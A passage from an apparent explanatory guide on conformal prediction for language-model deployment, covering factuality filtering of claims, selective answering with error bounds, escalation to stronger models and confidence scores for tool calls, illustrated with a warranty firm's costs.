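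A deployer can get closer to 10% by detecting failed sampling more reliably, but the Good-Turing estimate is a poor way to detect it. Across 29 combinations of model and question set, Azizi found that the estimate separated failed from successful sampling with an AUROC of only 0.550. At a 90% target, a rule based on the estimate added the catch-all to 88% of sets, and a rule based on the Query Oracle's calibration added it to 85%. Both overshot the target, with coverage near 99%. The likely cause is again consistent error. When a model gives the same wrong reply ten times, no answer appears only once, so the estimated missing mass is zero.

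A detector that Azizi trained on questions with known outcomes did better, with an AUROC of 0.780. It added the catch-all to 46% of sets, and in 57% of those cases the samples lacked a correct answer. Total coverage was 92%. If a detector did equally well on the warranty questions, the firm would still have to pass almost half of them to its staff, including many for which the model had already produced a correct answer.

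Azizi also used a classifier to predict failure from the wording of the question alone, before drawing any samples. Among the questions the classifier marked as answerable, coverage without a catch-all averaged 74%, compared with 65% overall. The classifier's mistakes also limit coverage. If 15% of the questions it marks as answerable have no correct sample, coverage among them can't exceed 85%, whatever threshold the firm sets.

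## How can a long answer be cut down to claims that are probably all true?

Prediction sets work when the answers are short enough to compare. A reply of several sentences contains many claims, any of which can be wrong. If each of six claims were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, 26% of replies would have at least one error. A prediction set of several such replies would hardly help the customer.

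*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents *conformal factuality*, a method that deletes doubtful claims from a single reply. It uses the same theorem as prediction sets, because a vaguer answer is compatible with more possible truths. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true whichever town in the state he was born in, so it covers a large set of birthplaces without listing them.

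### Finding the threshold

A language model first splits each answer into claims that staff can check one at a time. A scorer then gives each claim a number, which should be higher for true claims than for false ones. This number can be a judge's rating or the share of other sampled replies that support the claim. The deployer can get either one from text alone.

Suppose one of the warranty firm's calibration answers contains these six claims.

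| Claim | Score | Staff verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The dishwasher has a five-year warranty | 0.97 | True |
| The warranty covers the pump | 0.93 | True |
| The customer must show proof of purchase | 0.88 | True |
| Labour is free | 0.74 | False |
| The customer must book the repair through the firm | 0.61 | True |
| The repair takes two days | 0.35 | False |

To leave only true claims, the firm has to delete everything that scores 0.74 or less. The lowest safe threshold for an answer is therefore the score of its most convincing false claim, or 0 if it has none:

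$$r_i = \max\{\,s(c) : c \text{ is a false claim in answer } i\,\}.$$

The firm computes $r_i$ for 500 calibration answers and uses their conformal quantile as its threshold $\hat q$. For a 10% error target, this is again the 451st smallest value. If that value is 0.82 and a new answer has the same six scores, the firm keeps the first three claims and deletes the others. A language model then merges the remaining claims into a reply: "Your dishwasher has a five-year warranty, which covers the pump. Please have your proof of purchase ready."

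This removes both false claims, but also the true claim about booking the repair. With a 5% error target, the threshold would be the 476th smallest value. If that value were 0.95, only the first claim would remain.

### What the guarantee covers

If the calibration answers and the new one are exchangeable, then

$$P(\text{every claim kept in the new answer is true}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

A false claim remains only if the new answer's $r$ exceeds $\hat q$. The same ranking argument as before shows that, with 500 calibration answers, the probability of this is at most 50/501.

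The 90% refers to whole answers. On average, at least nine in ten filtered answers contain no false claim, and the rest may contain one or several. A claim counts as true if it follows from a reference the firm chose, such as its warranty terms. The method doesn't guarantee that the remaining claims answer the customer's question.

The filter can meet any target error rate because an empty answer counts as true, but a strict target may leave the customer with an empty answer. Prediction sets built from samples can't meet every target, because their error rate can't fall below the share of questions for which every sample is wrong.

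The threshold depends on the highest-scoring false claims. If 50 of the 500 calibration answers contain a false claim that scores 0.99 or more, the threshold is at least 0.99, even if the scorer rates every other claim well. When the score is agreement among samples, this can happen because the model repeats the same false claim in every sample.

The merging step can also introduce errors. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that merging neither adds to the claims nor drops any of them, but a language model may do either. The firm can avoid this by showing the customer the surviving claims as a list.

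Calibration now takes more checking, because the firm's staff must mark each claim as right or wrong, where before they marked only whole answers. For 500 answers with six claims each, they must check 3,000 claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto checked 50 GPT-4 answers for each of three datasets. On FActScore, which asks for short biographies, about 25% of the original answers were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but deleted around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully true answers by about 15 percentage points. On the MATH dataset of competition problems, deleting about 10% of the claims had a similar effect.

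The filter removed every claim from some answers. When this happened to a biography of a Colombian high jumper, the merging model wrote that it was uncertain and recommended a search engine.

### Adjusting the filter to the topic

A single threshold can be too strict for one topic and too lenient for another. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) let the threshold vary with features of the question. When the topics don't overlap, this amounts to calibrating on each topic separately. If false claims about ovens often score 0.9 but false claims about dishwashers rarely exceed 0.6, the firm can keep more of its dishwasher answers and still protect customers who ask about ovens.

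Each topic then needs its own calibration answers. With fewer than nine, a 10% error target would remove every claim from every answer on that topic. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) avoids fixed topics by predicting a suitable threshold from the prompt's embedding. It divides the claim scores by that prediction and calibrates one threshold for all the rescaled scores.

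Cherian and colleagues' method can also lower the target when 90% would leave too little text. It then keeps more of the answer but guarantees a lower probability that everything it keeps is true. This may be acceptable for a low-stakes question if the deployer shows the lower probability, but a firm that has promised 90% on every topic can't lower the target.

Cherian and colleagues also improve the filter by training the score. A claim's score can combine several signals, such as agreement among samples and the model's stated confidence. They adjust the weights of these signals so that the calibrated filter keeps as much text as possible. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Response*, pursue the same goal by combining scores from several language models.

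### Claims that depend on earlier claims

Deleting one step of a derivation can make the later steps meaningless. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of the proof that $\sqrt 2$ is irrational. The step "$p^2$ is even" follows from "$p^2 = 2q^2$", so a filter that deletes the equation leaves "$p^2$ is even" without support.

In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) require every remaining step to follow from the question, accepted facts and the steps before it, a property they call *coherent factuality*. A language model draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. For each possible threshold, the filter removes the claims that score too low, then any claim that relies on a removed one. For each calibration answer, the deployer finds the lowest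 threshold at and above which the filtered answer stays coherent, then uses the conformal quantile of these thresholds as the cutoff for new answers.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried calibrating the ordinary filter first and then removing unsupported steps. This deleted more than the target required, because the calibration did not account for the second round of deletions.

On MATH, the graph-based filter made 90% of the filtered answers coherent and kept close to 80% of the claims. At the same target, 64% of the error-free outputs still contained the correct final answer. The ordinary filter missed its targets under this stricter standard of coherence. The guarantee still holds with a poor graph if the checkers judge each filtered derivation as a whole, but the filter may then delete too much.

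The method suits answers with a logical order. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles. GPT-4o, which drew the graphs, also had difficulty with long derivations. A warranty reply has only some logical order, since "you can claim a free replacement" relies on "the warranty covers the pump", but the opening hours of the service desk don't rely on either.

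### How much of the answer survives

Average deletion rates don't show how many customers get a useful answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system puts relevant documents in the prompt, as the warranty firm does with its terms. They tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families, with 135 million to 117 billion parameters, on FActScore, MATH and Natural Questions. Each question came with a reference text sufficient to answer it. GPT-5-nano split the answers, merged the surviving claims and labelled them true or false. It agreed with two human annotators about 77% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

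To illustrate their new measures of usefulness, suppose the firm filters 100 answers. Forty end up empty, and 54 of the other 60 contain only true claims.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical factuality (the usual measure) | Answers with no false claim, including empty ones | 94% |
| Non-empty rate | Answers with at least one claim left | 60% |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Non-empty answers with no false claim | 54/60 = 90% |
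| Sufficient correctness | Answers with enough correct information to settle the question, say 44 | 44% |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, among answers that were sufficient before filtering, say 80 | 44/80 = 55% |

The last measure separates answers that the filter made inadequate from those that were already inadequate. Chen and colleagues found that at high factuality targets, every scorer kept only a small share of the true claims, and many answers became empty or too vague to be useful.

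*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports how severe this can be when the system searches for documents in several steps. The table gives the paper's results for GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model.

| Questions and target | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 80% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 70.3% |
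| Natural Questions, 90% | 32.0% | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| Natural Questions, 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA, 80% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA, 90% | 78.0% | 60.3% | 89.5% |
| TriviaQA, 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

A stricter target made non-empty answers more reliable on TriviaQA, but hardly did so on Natural Questions, where the filter met its 95% target almost entirely by returning empty answers. Raising the target there from 80% to 95% emptied most of the answers that were not already empty, but the share of non-empty answers with full support rose by less than two points.

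The likely cause is the score, which measures how similar a claim is to the retrieved documents and how similar those documents are to the question. A false claim on the right subject can score as high as a true one. For example, "the warranty lasts two years" and "the warranty lasts five years" are both similar to the page of the terms that covers the warranty.

The small calibration set made things worse. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 answers at a time, so the threshold for a 95% target was the largest of the 30 values of $r$, and one very convincing false claim could set it for every new answer. A larger calibration set would make the threshold less sensitive to single claims, but it wouldn't help if the score doesn't separate true claims from false ones.

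### Small models as scorers

A small model can sometimes score claims as well as a larger one. Chen and colleagues scored claims using both language models and *entailment models*, small networks trained to judge whether one text supports another. On the biographies, an entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or beat the language models when it compared each claim with the whole reference text. On MATH, the language models kept more true claims, perhaps because checking a step of algebra takes more than comparing texts.

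Chen and colleagues say the entailment model reduces computation by a factor of over 100. Their estimates for processing 2,000 tokens once imply a factor of about 29 compared with gpt-oss-20b and 67 compared with Qwen3-8B. If the language model rates each claim five times and the ratings are averaged, as in many of their experiments, the factors rise to about 150 and 335. Either way, the warranty firm could run the entailment model on its own machines instead of making an API call for each claim.

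Larger language models were not reliably better scorers. Scoring improved with size in the Llama family, but Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as the 32-billion version. Asking for a number worked better than asking for yes or no. Averaging several ratings and giving the scorer the reference text also helped, but asking it to reason step by step made no consistent difference.

### When the claims differ from the calibration claims

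Chen and colleagues then deliberately broke exchangeability. In one experiment, they calibrated on the 50 GPT-4 answers per dataset that Mohri and Hashimoto had checked, but filtered answers from smaller open models. Factuality fell below the target at the stricter levels, most clearly on MATH. Calibrating on 50 answers from the model being filtered avoided this drop.

When Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, some entailment scorers appeared to withstand the change, but only because they deleted most of the true claims. The same scorers did not consistently withstand it when Llama 3.2 3B and SmolLM2 360M wrote the answers. A deployer therefore can't reuse another firm's checked claims, even for the same questions.

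In another experiment, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with *distractors*, plausible false claims written by GPT-5-nano. They kept only distractors that the model classified as claims it could have generated. Factuality fell sharply as the share of distractors rose, and on MATH it was well below target even at 10%. Even a small share affects many answers. If each of six true claims has a 10% chance of being replaced, 47% of answers will contain at least one distractor.

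Adding distractors (convincing false claims) to the calibration set restored the guarantee when their share was at least as high as in the live answers. With 25% distractors in the live answers, calibrating with 10% was not enough, while calibrating with 25% brought factuality back to the target. But many more answers became empty, because the distractors raised the threshold, which also removed true claims with similar scores. A deployer also doesn't know in advance how many distractors its model will produce.

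These distractors are a harder test than ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues chose them to be convincing. The test is still fair to the scorer, because the errors that reach customers are the ones it rates as likely to be true.

### Is a shorter answer worth having?

Deletion adds no knowledge, so if the model wrongly says that labour is free, the filter can remove the claim but can't tell the customer what labour costs. Deletion can also mislead. In the dishwasher example, the filter removed the requirement to book the repair through the firm. A customer who reads only that the warranty covers the pump may hire a plumber and lose the right to a refund, even though every remaining claim is true. The firm can reduce this risk by having the splitter keep conditions attached to the claims they limit, as in "the warranty covers the pump if the customer books the repair through the firm".

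Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, choose among whole answers instead of deleting claims. They draw 20 answers, multiply the claim scores within each one, and discard the answers whose product falls below a calibrated threshold. The system then picks one of the remaining answers or declines to answer. The six dishwasher claims have a product of 0.13, while a reply with only the first three would score 0.79. At the price used above for Claude Fable 5.2, 20 samples cost $1.28 per question.

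On MATH, this worked clearly better than deletion. At targets of 60% and above, the ordinary filter left many solutions incomplete, while the answers that Emmenegger and colleagues selected were complete much more often. On biographies, the selected answers were also more helpful when they weren't empty. But when refusals counted too, the ordinary filter scored higher, because the language model used as a judge rated a heavily cut biography above "I don't know". Human readers may rate them differently, but this result supports the reply that a short true answer is often better than none.

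*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) proposes making a claim vaguer instead of deleting it. "The repair takes two days" could become "the repair usually takes less than two weeks". Another option is to have the model complete the filtered answer. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues did this with coherent derivations filtered at a 95% target, the error rate fell from 28% for the original answers to 10%. Completing the ordinary filter's output reduced it only to 26%. The completed text loses the conformal guarantee because the model adds claims that the filter hasn't checked.

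For the warranty firm, the savings depend heavily on how many answers end up empty. Suppose again that a wrong answer costs €40 and an employee check costs €5, and that staff handle every emptied answer. If a share $e$ of answers is empty, the average cost is at most $40\alpha + 5e$ euros, compared with €5 for checking everything. A 90% target is therefore guaranteed to save money only if fewer than 20% of answers are empty, and a 95% target only if fewer than 60% are. At the 95% target, the cost would be at most €4.58 per answer with the emptying rate from the TriviaQA experiment. With the rate from Natural Questions, the bound would rise to €6.52, and the firm might do better to have its staff check every answer. These figures leave out the cost of customers who write again because their answer was too short.

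## How can a deployer bound the error rate of the answers it lets through?

A deployer can also leave the text of answers alone and use selective prediction, which delivers only those whose confidence score reaches a threshold. Let $g(X)$ be 1 if the system answers question $X$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\ell$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define the answer rate $\phi$ and the selective risk $R$ as

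$$\phi = E[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell\, g(X)]}{\phi}.$$

Any signal that ranks answers can serve as the score, whether or not a calibration map has turned it into a probability.

### Declining by cost

The classic rule for when to decline goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. Suppose a wrong answer costs $c_e$, a refusal costs $c_r$ and a right answer costs nothing. Delivering an answer that has probability $p$ of being wrong costs $p\,c_e$ on average, while declining always costs $c_r$. *Chow's rule* is therefore to decline whenever

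$$p > \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

If an error costs €40 and an employee check costs €5, the limit is again an error rate of 12.5%. When the firm separates the delivery questions into domestic and international orders, the 500 domestic answers marked 95% have an error rate of 10%, and every other group has at least 30%. The firm therefore sends those 500 answers unchecked, which costs €2,000 in errors, and checks the rest for €2,500. The total is €4,500, which is €500 less than checking everything.

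Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities and known costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that meaningful costs are often hard to name, for instance when setting the point at which an autopilot should hand over to the driver. A manager can instead limit selective risk, which is the average error rate of the delivered answers. This leads to different decisions, because Chow's rule limits the chance of error for each delivered answer. If the firm allowed a selective risk of 12.5%, it could also deliver 71 of the domestic answers marked 70%, since the 500 better answers would bring the average down. Each of those 71 would have an expected error cost of €12, compared with €5 for a check.

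### Reading a risk curve

A *risk curve* plots selective risk against the answer rate. For the warranty model, the curve ends at a risk of 29%, where the firm answers every question. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and moves the firm left along the curve. A perfect score would keep the risk at zero up to an answer rate of 71%, while a random score would leave the expected risk at 29% however many questions the firm declined.

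The table shows how quickly the answer rate falls as the ranking gets weaker, assuming that 29% of answers are wrong and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC of the score | Answer rate at 15% risk | At 10% risk | At 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 84% | 79% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 79% | 68% | 50% |
| 0.78 | 61% | 39% | 14% |
| 0.61 | 5% | 0.2% | Practically 0% |

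The last row has the same AUROC that Hayes and colleagues found for stated confidence. At that AUROC, the firm would have to decline nearly every question to halve its error rate.

Real curves are less smooth. The warranty model outputs only two confidence levels, so its curve has two points: a risk of 15% at an answer rate of 60%, and a risk of 29% at 100%. No threshold on this score can bring the risk below 15%. A curve can also rise as the threshold gets stricter. If an outdated warranty term causes confident errors, the 100 highest-scoring answers might include 12 wrong ones, while the top 300 include 24. The risk would be 12% at the stricter threshold and 8% at the looser one.

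### Certifying a threshold fixed in advance

A risk curve from 500 checked questions is only an estimate. To turn one point on it into a guarantee, the firm can fix the threshold before looking at the data and count the errors among the answers that pass. If the questions are independent draws from the same source, the number of errors $k$ among $n$ delivered answers follows a binomial distribution. The upper bound $b$ on the selective risk is the solution of

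$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

If the true error rate were $b$, the firm would see $k$ or fewer errors with probability $\delta$. The true error rate exceeds $b$ for at most a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets.

Suppose the firm chooses 95% confidence, so $\delta = 0.05$, and finds 9 errors in 300 delivered answers. The observed error rate is 3%, but the upper bound is about 5.2%. The firm could have certified a risk of 5% only with 8 or fewer errors.

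Certifying a low error rate takes many answers. With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = 0.05$. A bound under 1% takes 299 delivered answers without an error, since $0.99^{299}$ is just below 0.05. If the firm finds one error, it needs 473 answers. These counts exclude questions the system declined, so at an answer rate of 50% the firm would need about 600 questions to get 299 answers, though its staff would only have to check those 299.

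### Choosing the threshold from the data

The firm usually wants the loosest threshold that meets its target, and has to choose it using the same data. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best results, that threshold may have done well only by chance.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure uses a binary search to limit the number of thresholds it tries. It sorts the calibration answers by score and computes the binomial bound for a threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the target, the search moves to a looser threshold, and if not, to a stricter one. A search over $m$ answers takes $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps, so each step uses $\delta / \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ to keep the total chance of a false bound below $\delta$. With 500 answers and $\delta = 5\%$, each of the nine steps uses 0.56%. This raises the bound for 9 errors in 300 answers from 5.2% to about 6.5%.

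One test used an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier was wrong on about 6.5% of images. With a target error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence, the procedure kept the classifier's answers for 78.6% of the test images, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. Calibration used about 5,000 labelled images, far more than most deployers have.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the deployer tests the hypothesis that its risk is above the target $\alpha$, and uses only thresholds for which it can reject that hypothesis. For selective prediction, the p-value is the binomial probability of seeing no more errors than were observed if the risk were exactly $\alpha$. The following table shows made-up results for 500 warranty questions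 and a 10% target.

| Threshold | Answers delivered | Wrong | Observed risk | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 0.008 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 11 | 5.5% | 0.017 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 0.029 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 38 | 9.5% | 0.41 |

The simplest way to allow for several tests is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides $\delta$ by the number of tests. With four thresholds, each p-value must be at most 0.0125, so only the threshold of 0.95 passes.

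*Fixed-sequence testing*, which Quach and colleagues also use for their prediction sets, does better here. The firm tests each threshold at the full 5%, in an order chosen in advance (usually from strict to loose), until one fails. In this example, it can use a threshold of 0.80 and answer 60% of questions. It doesn't need to correct for multiple tests because it can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%.

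The sequence can certify a threshold only if enough answers reach the first one tested. At a 10% target, a threshold needs at least 29 delivered answers to pass, even if all of them are correct. If the firm starts with a threshold that only 20 answers reach, the first test fails and testing stops with nothing certified. Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds with fewer than 25 answers in their image experiment.

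Learn then Test also works when the risk rises and falls along the curve, and when the deployer has several settings or several error limits. For example, the firm could require that at most 10% of all delivered answers are wrong, and at most 5% of those about safety. It would compute a p-value for each limit and use the larger.

### High probability or on average

The binomial methods give a *high-probability bound*, which fails for at most a share $\delta$ of calibration sets. *Conformal risk control*, a 2024 method from some of the same researchers, bounds an average instead. It applies to any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the threshold gets stricter. If $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration question $i$ at threshold $\lambda$, the deployer picks the loosest threshold for which

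$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

If the questions are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new one is then at most $\alpha$. The 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible loss on the new question. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives missed coverage as an example loss, and with that choice the rule reproduces split conformal prediction.

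As with split conformal prediction, this average includes lucky and unlucky calibration sets, and a deployer has only one. In the earlier example, 48% of calibration sets gave coverage below the 90% target.

Conformal risk control also can't bound selective risk directly, because a stricter threshold can raise the error rate among delivered answers. It can bound the share of *all* questions that get a wrong answer, counting refusals as harmless, because a stricter threshold never raises that share. With 500 questions and a 5% target, the rule allows 24 wrong answers. The loosest threshold in the table that qualifies is 0.80, which lets through 20. But the system delivers only 300 answers at that threshold, so 6.7% of delivered answers are wrong even though the system meets its 5% target. This gap can widen as the system answers fewer questions.

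### Abstaining with free text

A method must define what counts as a correct answer before it can count errors in generated text. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) samples several responses and has the model rate how similar they are. As *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) explains, the system declines to answer when the score is below a threshold set by conformal risk control. A second conformal step calibrates how similar two responses must be to count as a match. The method kept the rate of wrong answers within its bounds on the question sets tested. It declined noticeably less often than methods based on token probabilities on one dataset with long responses, and performed about the same as them on the short answers of TriviaQA.

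*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) counts an answer as correct if it entails the reference answer. For example, "The warranty covers the pump until 2028" is correct when the reference is "The warranty covers the pump", even though the wording differs. The method limits the share of delivered answers that fail this test. One version learns from answers with entailment labels, and a semi-supervised version also uses unlabeled answers, which can reduce the checking the deployer has to do.

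However, checking only that the answer entails the reference doesn't catch false additions. "The warranty covers the pump and labour is free" also entails the reference, even if labour isn't free. The firm could avoid this by requiring every claim in the answer to follow from the warranty terms, but it would then reject more answers.

### Accepting answers in batches

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, select acceptable answers from a batch. They first train a small classifier on checked answers to predict whether a new answer is acceptable, using signals such as the similarity among 20 samples. On a separate calibration set of $n$ answers, they then compute a *conformal p-value* for each new answer $j$ with score $\hat A_j$:

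$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{unacceptable calibration answers that score at least } \hat A_j\}}{n+1}.$$

A small p-value means that few bad calibration answers scored as high as the answer being tested. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$, and accepts the $k$ answers with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the firm has 499 calibration answers and 100 new emails, and allows up to 10% of the answers it accepts to be bad. At one cutoff, 19 bad calibration answers score high enough, which gives a p-value of 20/500, or 4%, so the firm should expect about four bad answers above that cutoff among the 100 emails. If 50 of the new answers score that high, the estimated share of bad ones is 4/50, or 8%, and the firm can accept them. At a looser cutoff, the p-value might be 7%, with 60 new answers above the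 cutoff. The estimated share would then be 7/60, or 11.7%, which is over the limit.

This controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of bad answers among those accepted, counting the share as zero when no answers are accepted. The guarantee holds on average, so the share in a particular batch can exceed the bound. The cutoff also depends on the other answers in the batch, so the method suits a firm that replies to emails overnight better than one that answers a live chat.

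On TriviaQA, the method kept the average share of bad answers at or below the target. About a quarter of LLaMA-2-13B-chat's answers were bad, and at a 5% target the method accepted half of its good answers and roughly 40% of its answers overall. Half of OPT-13B's answers were bad, and the method accepted almost no answers from it at the same target. Accepting answers that the model gave a 95% chance of being true missed the target and found fewer of the good answers.

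About 500 checked answers were enough for good results, 350 for the classifier and its settings and 150 for calibration. But what the guarantee means depends on how "acceptable" is defined. On TriviaQA, an answer passed if its wording overlapped enough with the reference. In a test on chest X-ray reports, a report passed if it agreed with a radiologist's on at least 12 of 14 findings, so an "acceptable" report could still get two wrong.

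### Escalating to a stronger model

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to guarantee how often a language model's judgments agree with people's. The model compares two texts and states which is better. If its confidence is below a threshold, a stronger model judges instead, and if the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system declines to answer. Fixed-sequence testing on about 500 human-labeled examples sets the thresholds.

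The system measures confidence by imitating several human annotators. It prompts the judge five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averages the probabilities the judge assigns to its choice. For GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval dataset, this average had an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.550 for the confidence the judge stated. A deployer without token probabilities could count the judge's five votes instead, though this gives a coarser score.

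The experiment used a target of 85% agreement and $\delta = 0.1$ on 1,000 random splits of ChatArena, a set of real conversations with chat assistants.

| Method | Answer rate | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 when its raw confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, with the loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration set | 60.9% | 54.4% |
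| Three models with tested thresholds | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The third row shows that without the hypothesis test, the firm would miss its target almost half the time. With tested thresholds, the error rate among delivered judgments averaged 14.2%, compared with about 22% when GPT-4 judged every case. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90%, the cascade judged 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of splits.

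Escalation also saves money when the cheap models settle many cases. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the judgments that the system delivered on ChatArena. The cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once when it used five prompts per judge. With one prompt per judge, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and answered 60.9% of cases. At an 80% target, the one-prompt version answered 77.6% at about a fifth of the cost.

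The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. The guarantees hold for any model, but the answer rates do not carry over to newer ones. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tests how well newer open models decide whether to solve a question or escalate it to a stronger system, but offers no error guarantee. It scores these decisions with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights both choices equally. On mathematics questions, Qwen3-4B scored only 0.51 when a prompt asked it to choose before answering. Using agreement among five sampled answers to decide scored 0.78, close to the 0.80 of a version trained to make this choice. A deployer can therefore get much of the benefit of training without access to the weights, but has to pay for five answers before deciding whether to escalate.

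### Tool calls

Many systems let a model call functions that look up an order, issue a refund or delete a record. A customer who gets a wrong answer can ask again, but the firm may not be able to reverse a wrong refund, so it has to decide beforehand whether to allow the call.

Ye and colleagues tested how well confidence scores identify wrong function calls. They used eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of requests with known correct calls. The table gives average AUROC on the 1,000 answerable requests alone, and again after adding calls that a model made when the function it was given could not meet the request.

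| Score | Answerable requests | With unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total log probability, meaningful tokens only | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Total log probability, all tokens | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Least probable token | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Length of the call | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The meaningful tokens are those that determine whether to call a function, which one, how many times and with what arguments. The format dictates the other tokens, such as equals signs. Scoring only the meaningful tokens gave a small gain that was not statistically significant. Total log probability's advantage over semantic entropy was statistically significant only when the data included unanswerable requests.

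Agreement can be computed from text alone, so a deployer loses only 0.02 to 0.07 AUROC if the provider hides token probabilities. However, the samples must be grouped in the right way. The rows for entropy and agreement treat two calls as the same if they use the same function with the same values, in any order. On Qwen2.5-7B, grouping calls with an entailment model, as for ordinary text, reduced AUROC to 0.60, compared with 0.75 for matching the exact text.

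Repeated sampling is weaker here because calls leave the model little room to vary. The average token in a call had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary search questions, so the model often repeats a wrong call in every sample. Raising the temperature to 1.5 improved semantic entropy by up to 0.04, but deployers can't do this on the newest models.

Declining the 30% of calls with the worst scores raised accuracy from just under 92% to 96% on the simplest tasks, and from 79% to 86% on tasks that required several calls and a choice of functions. When the requests included unanswerable ones, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points. These figures come from the best score in the table, which requires token probabilities. Stronger models make fewer wrong calls, but Ye and colleagues could not test this score on leading models that do not provide token probabilities.

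Even the 10% of calls with the best scores had too many errors for costly actions. When the system ran only these calls, about 3% were wrong, or about 5% with unanswerable requests included. Suppose a wrong refund costs the firm €400 and an employee can confirm one for €5. Under Chow's rule, the firm should skip confirmation only if the chance of error is at most 1.25%, so at these error rates someone should confirm every refund. The firm can still let the model look up orders on its own, because a wrong lookup changes nothing and can be run again. If the firm later wants to automate refunds, it should calibrate on refund calls alone, since their error rate could be much higher than the average across all calls.

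## What do these guarantees leave out even when nothing changes?

Like the average error rate for function calls, a conformal guarantee can hide large differences, because it is an average over questions. Suppose 80% of the warranty firm's questions are easy, and its prediction sets contain a correct answer for 95% of them. The other 20% are hard, and the sets contain a correct answer for only 70% of those. Overall coverage is then

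$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90,$$

so the firm has met its 90% target. Out of 1,000 customers, 100 get a set without a correct answer, and 60 of them asked a hard question. A customer with a hard question who reads "90%" has a 30% chance of a miss.

Noh and colleagues measured such a gap on MedLFQA, a set of long answers to medical questions. They sorted the answers into three groups by their risk of containing false claims, then applied Mohri and Hashimoto's filter with a single threshold and an 80% target. The filter left only true claims in 80% of answers overall, but in 84% of the low-risk answers and 73% of the high-risk ones.

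An average can also be accurate when many individual decisions are wrong. Yang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B to choose between solving a question and escalating it. It attempted 82.4% of the mathematics questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right. Attempting every question would have been right 81.8% of the time.

### Why no method can cover every question

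A customer would prefer a stronger promise, that coverage is at least 90% for the exact question asked:

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x.$$

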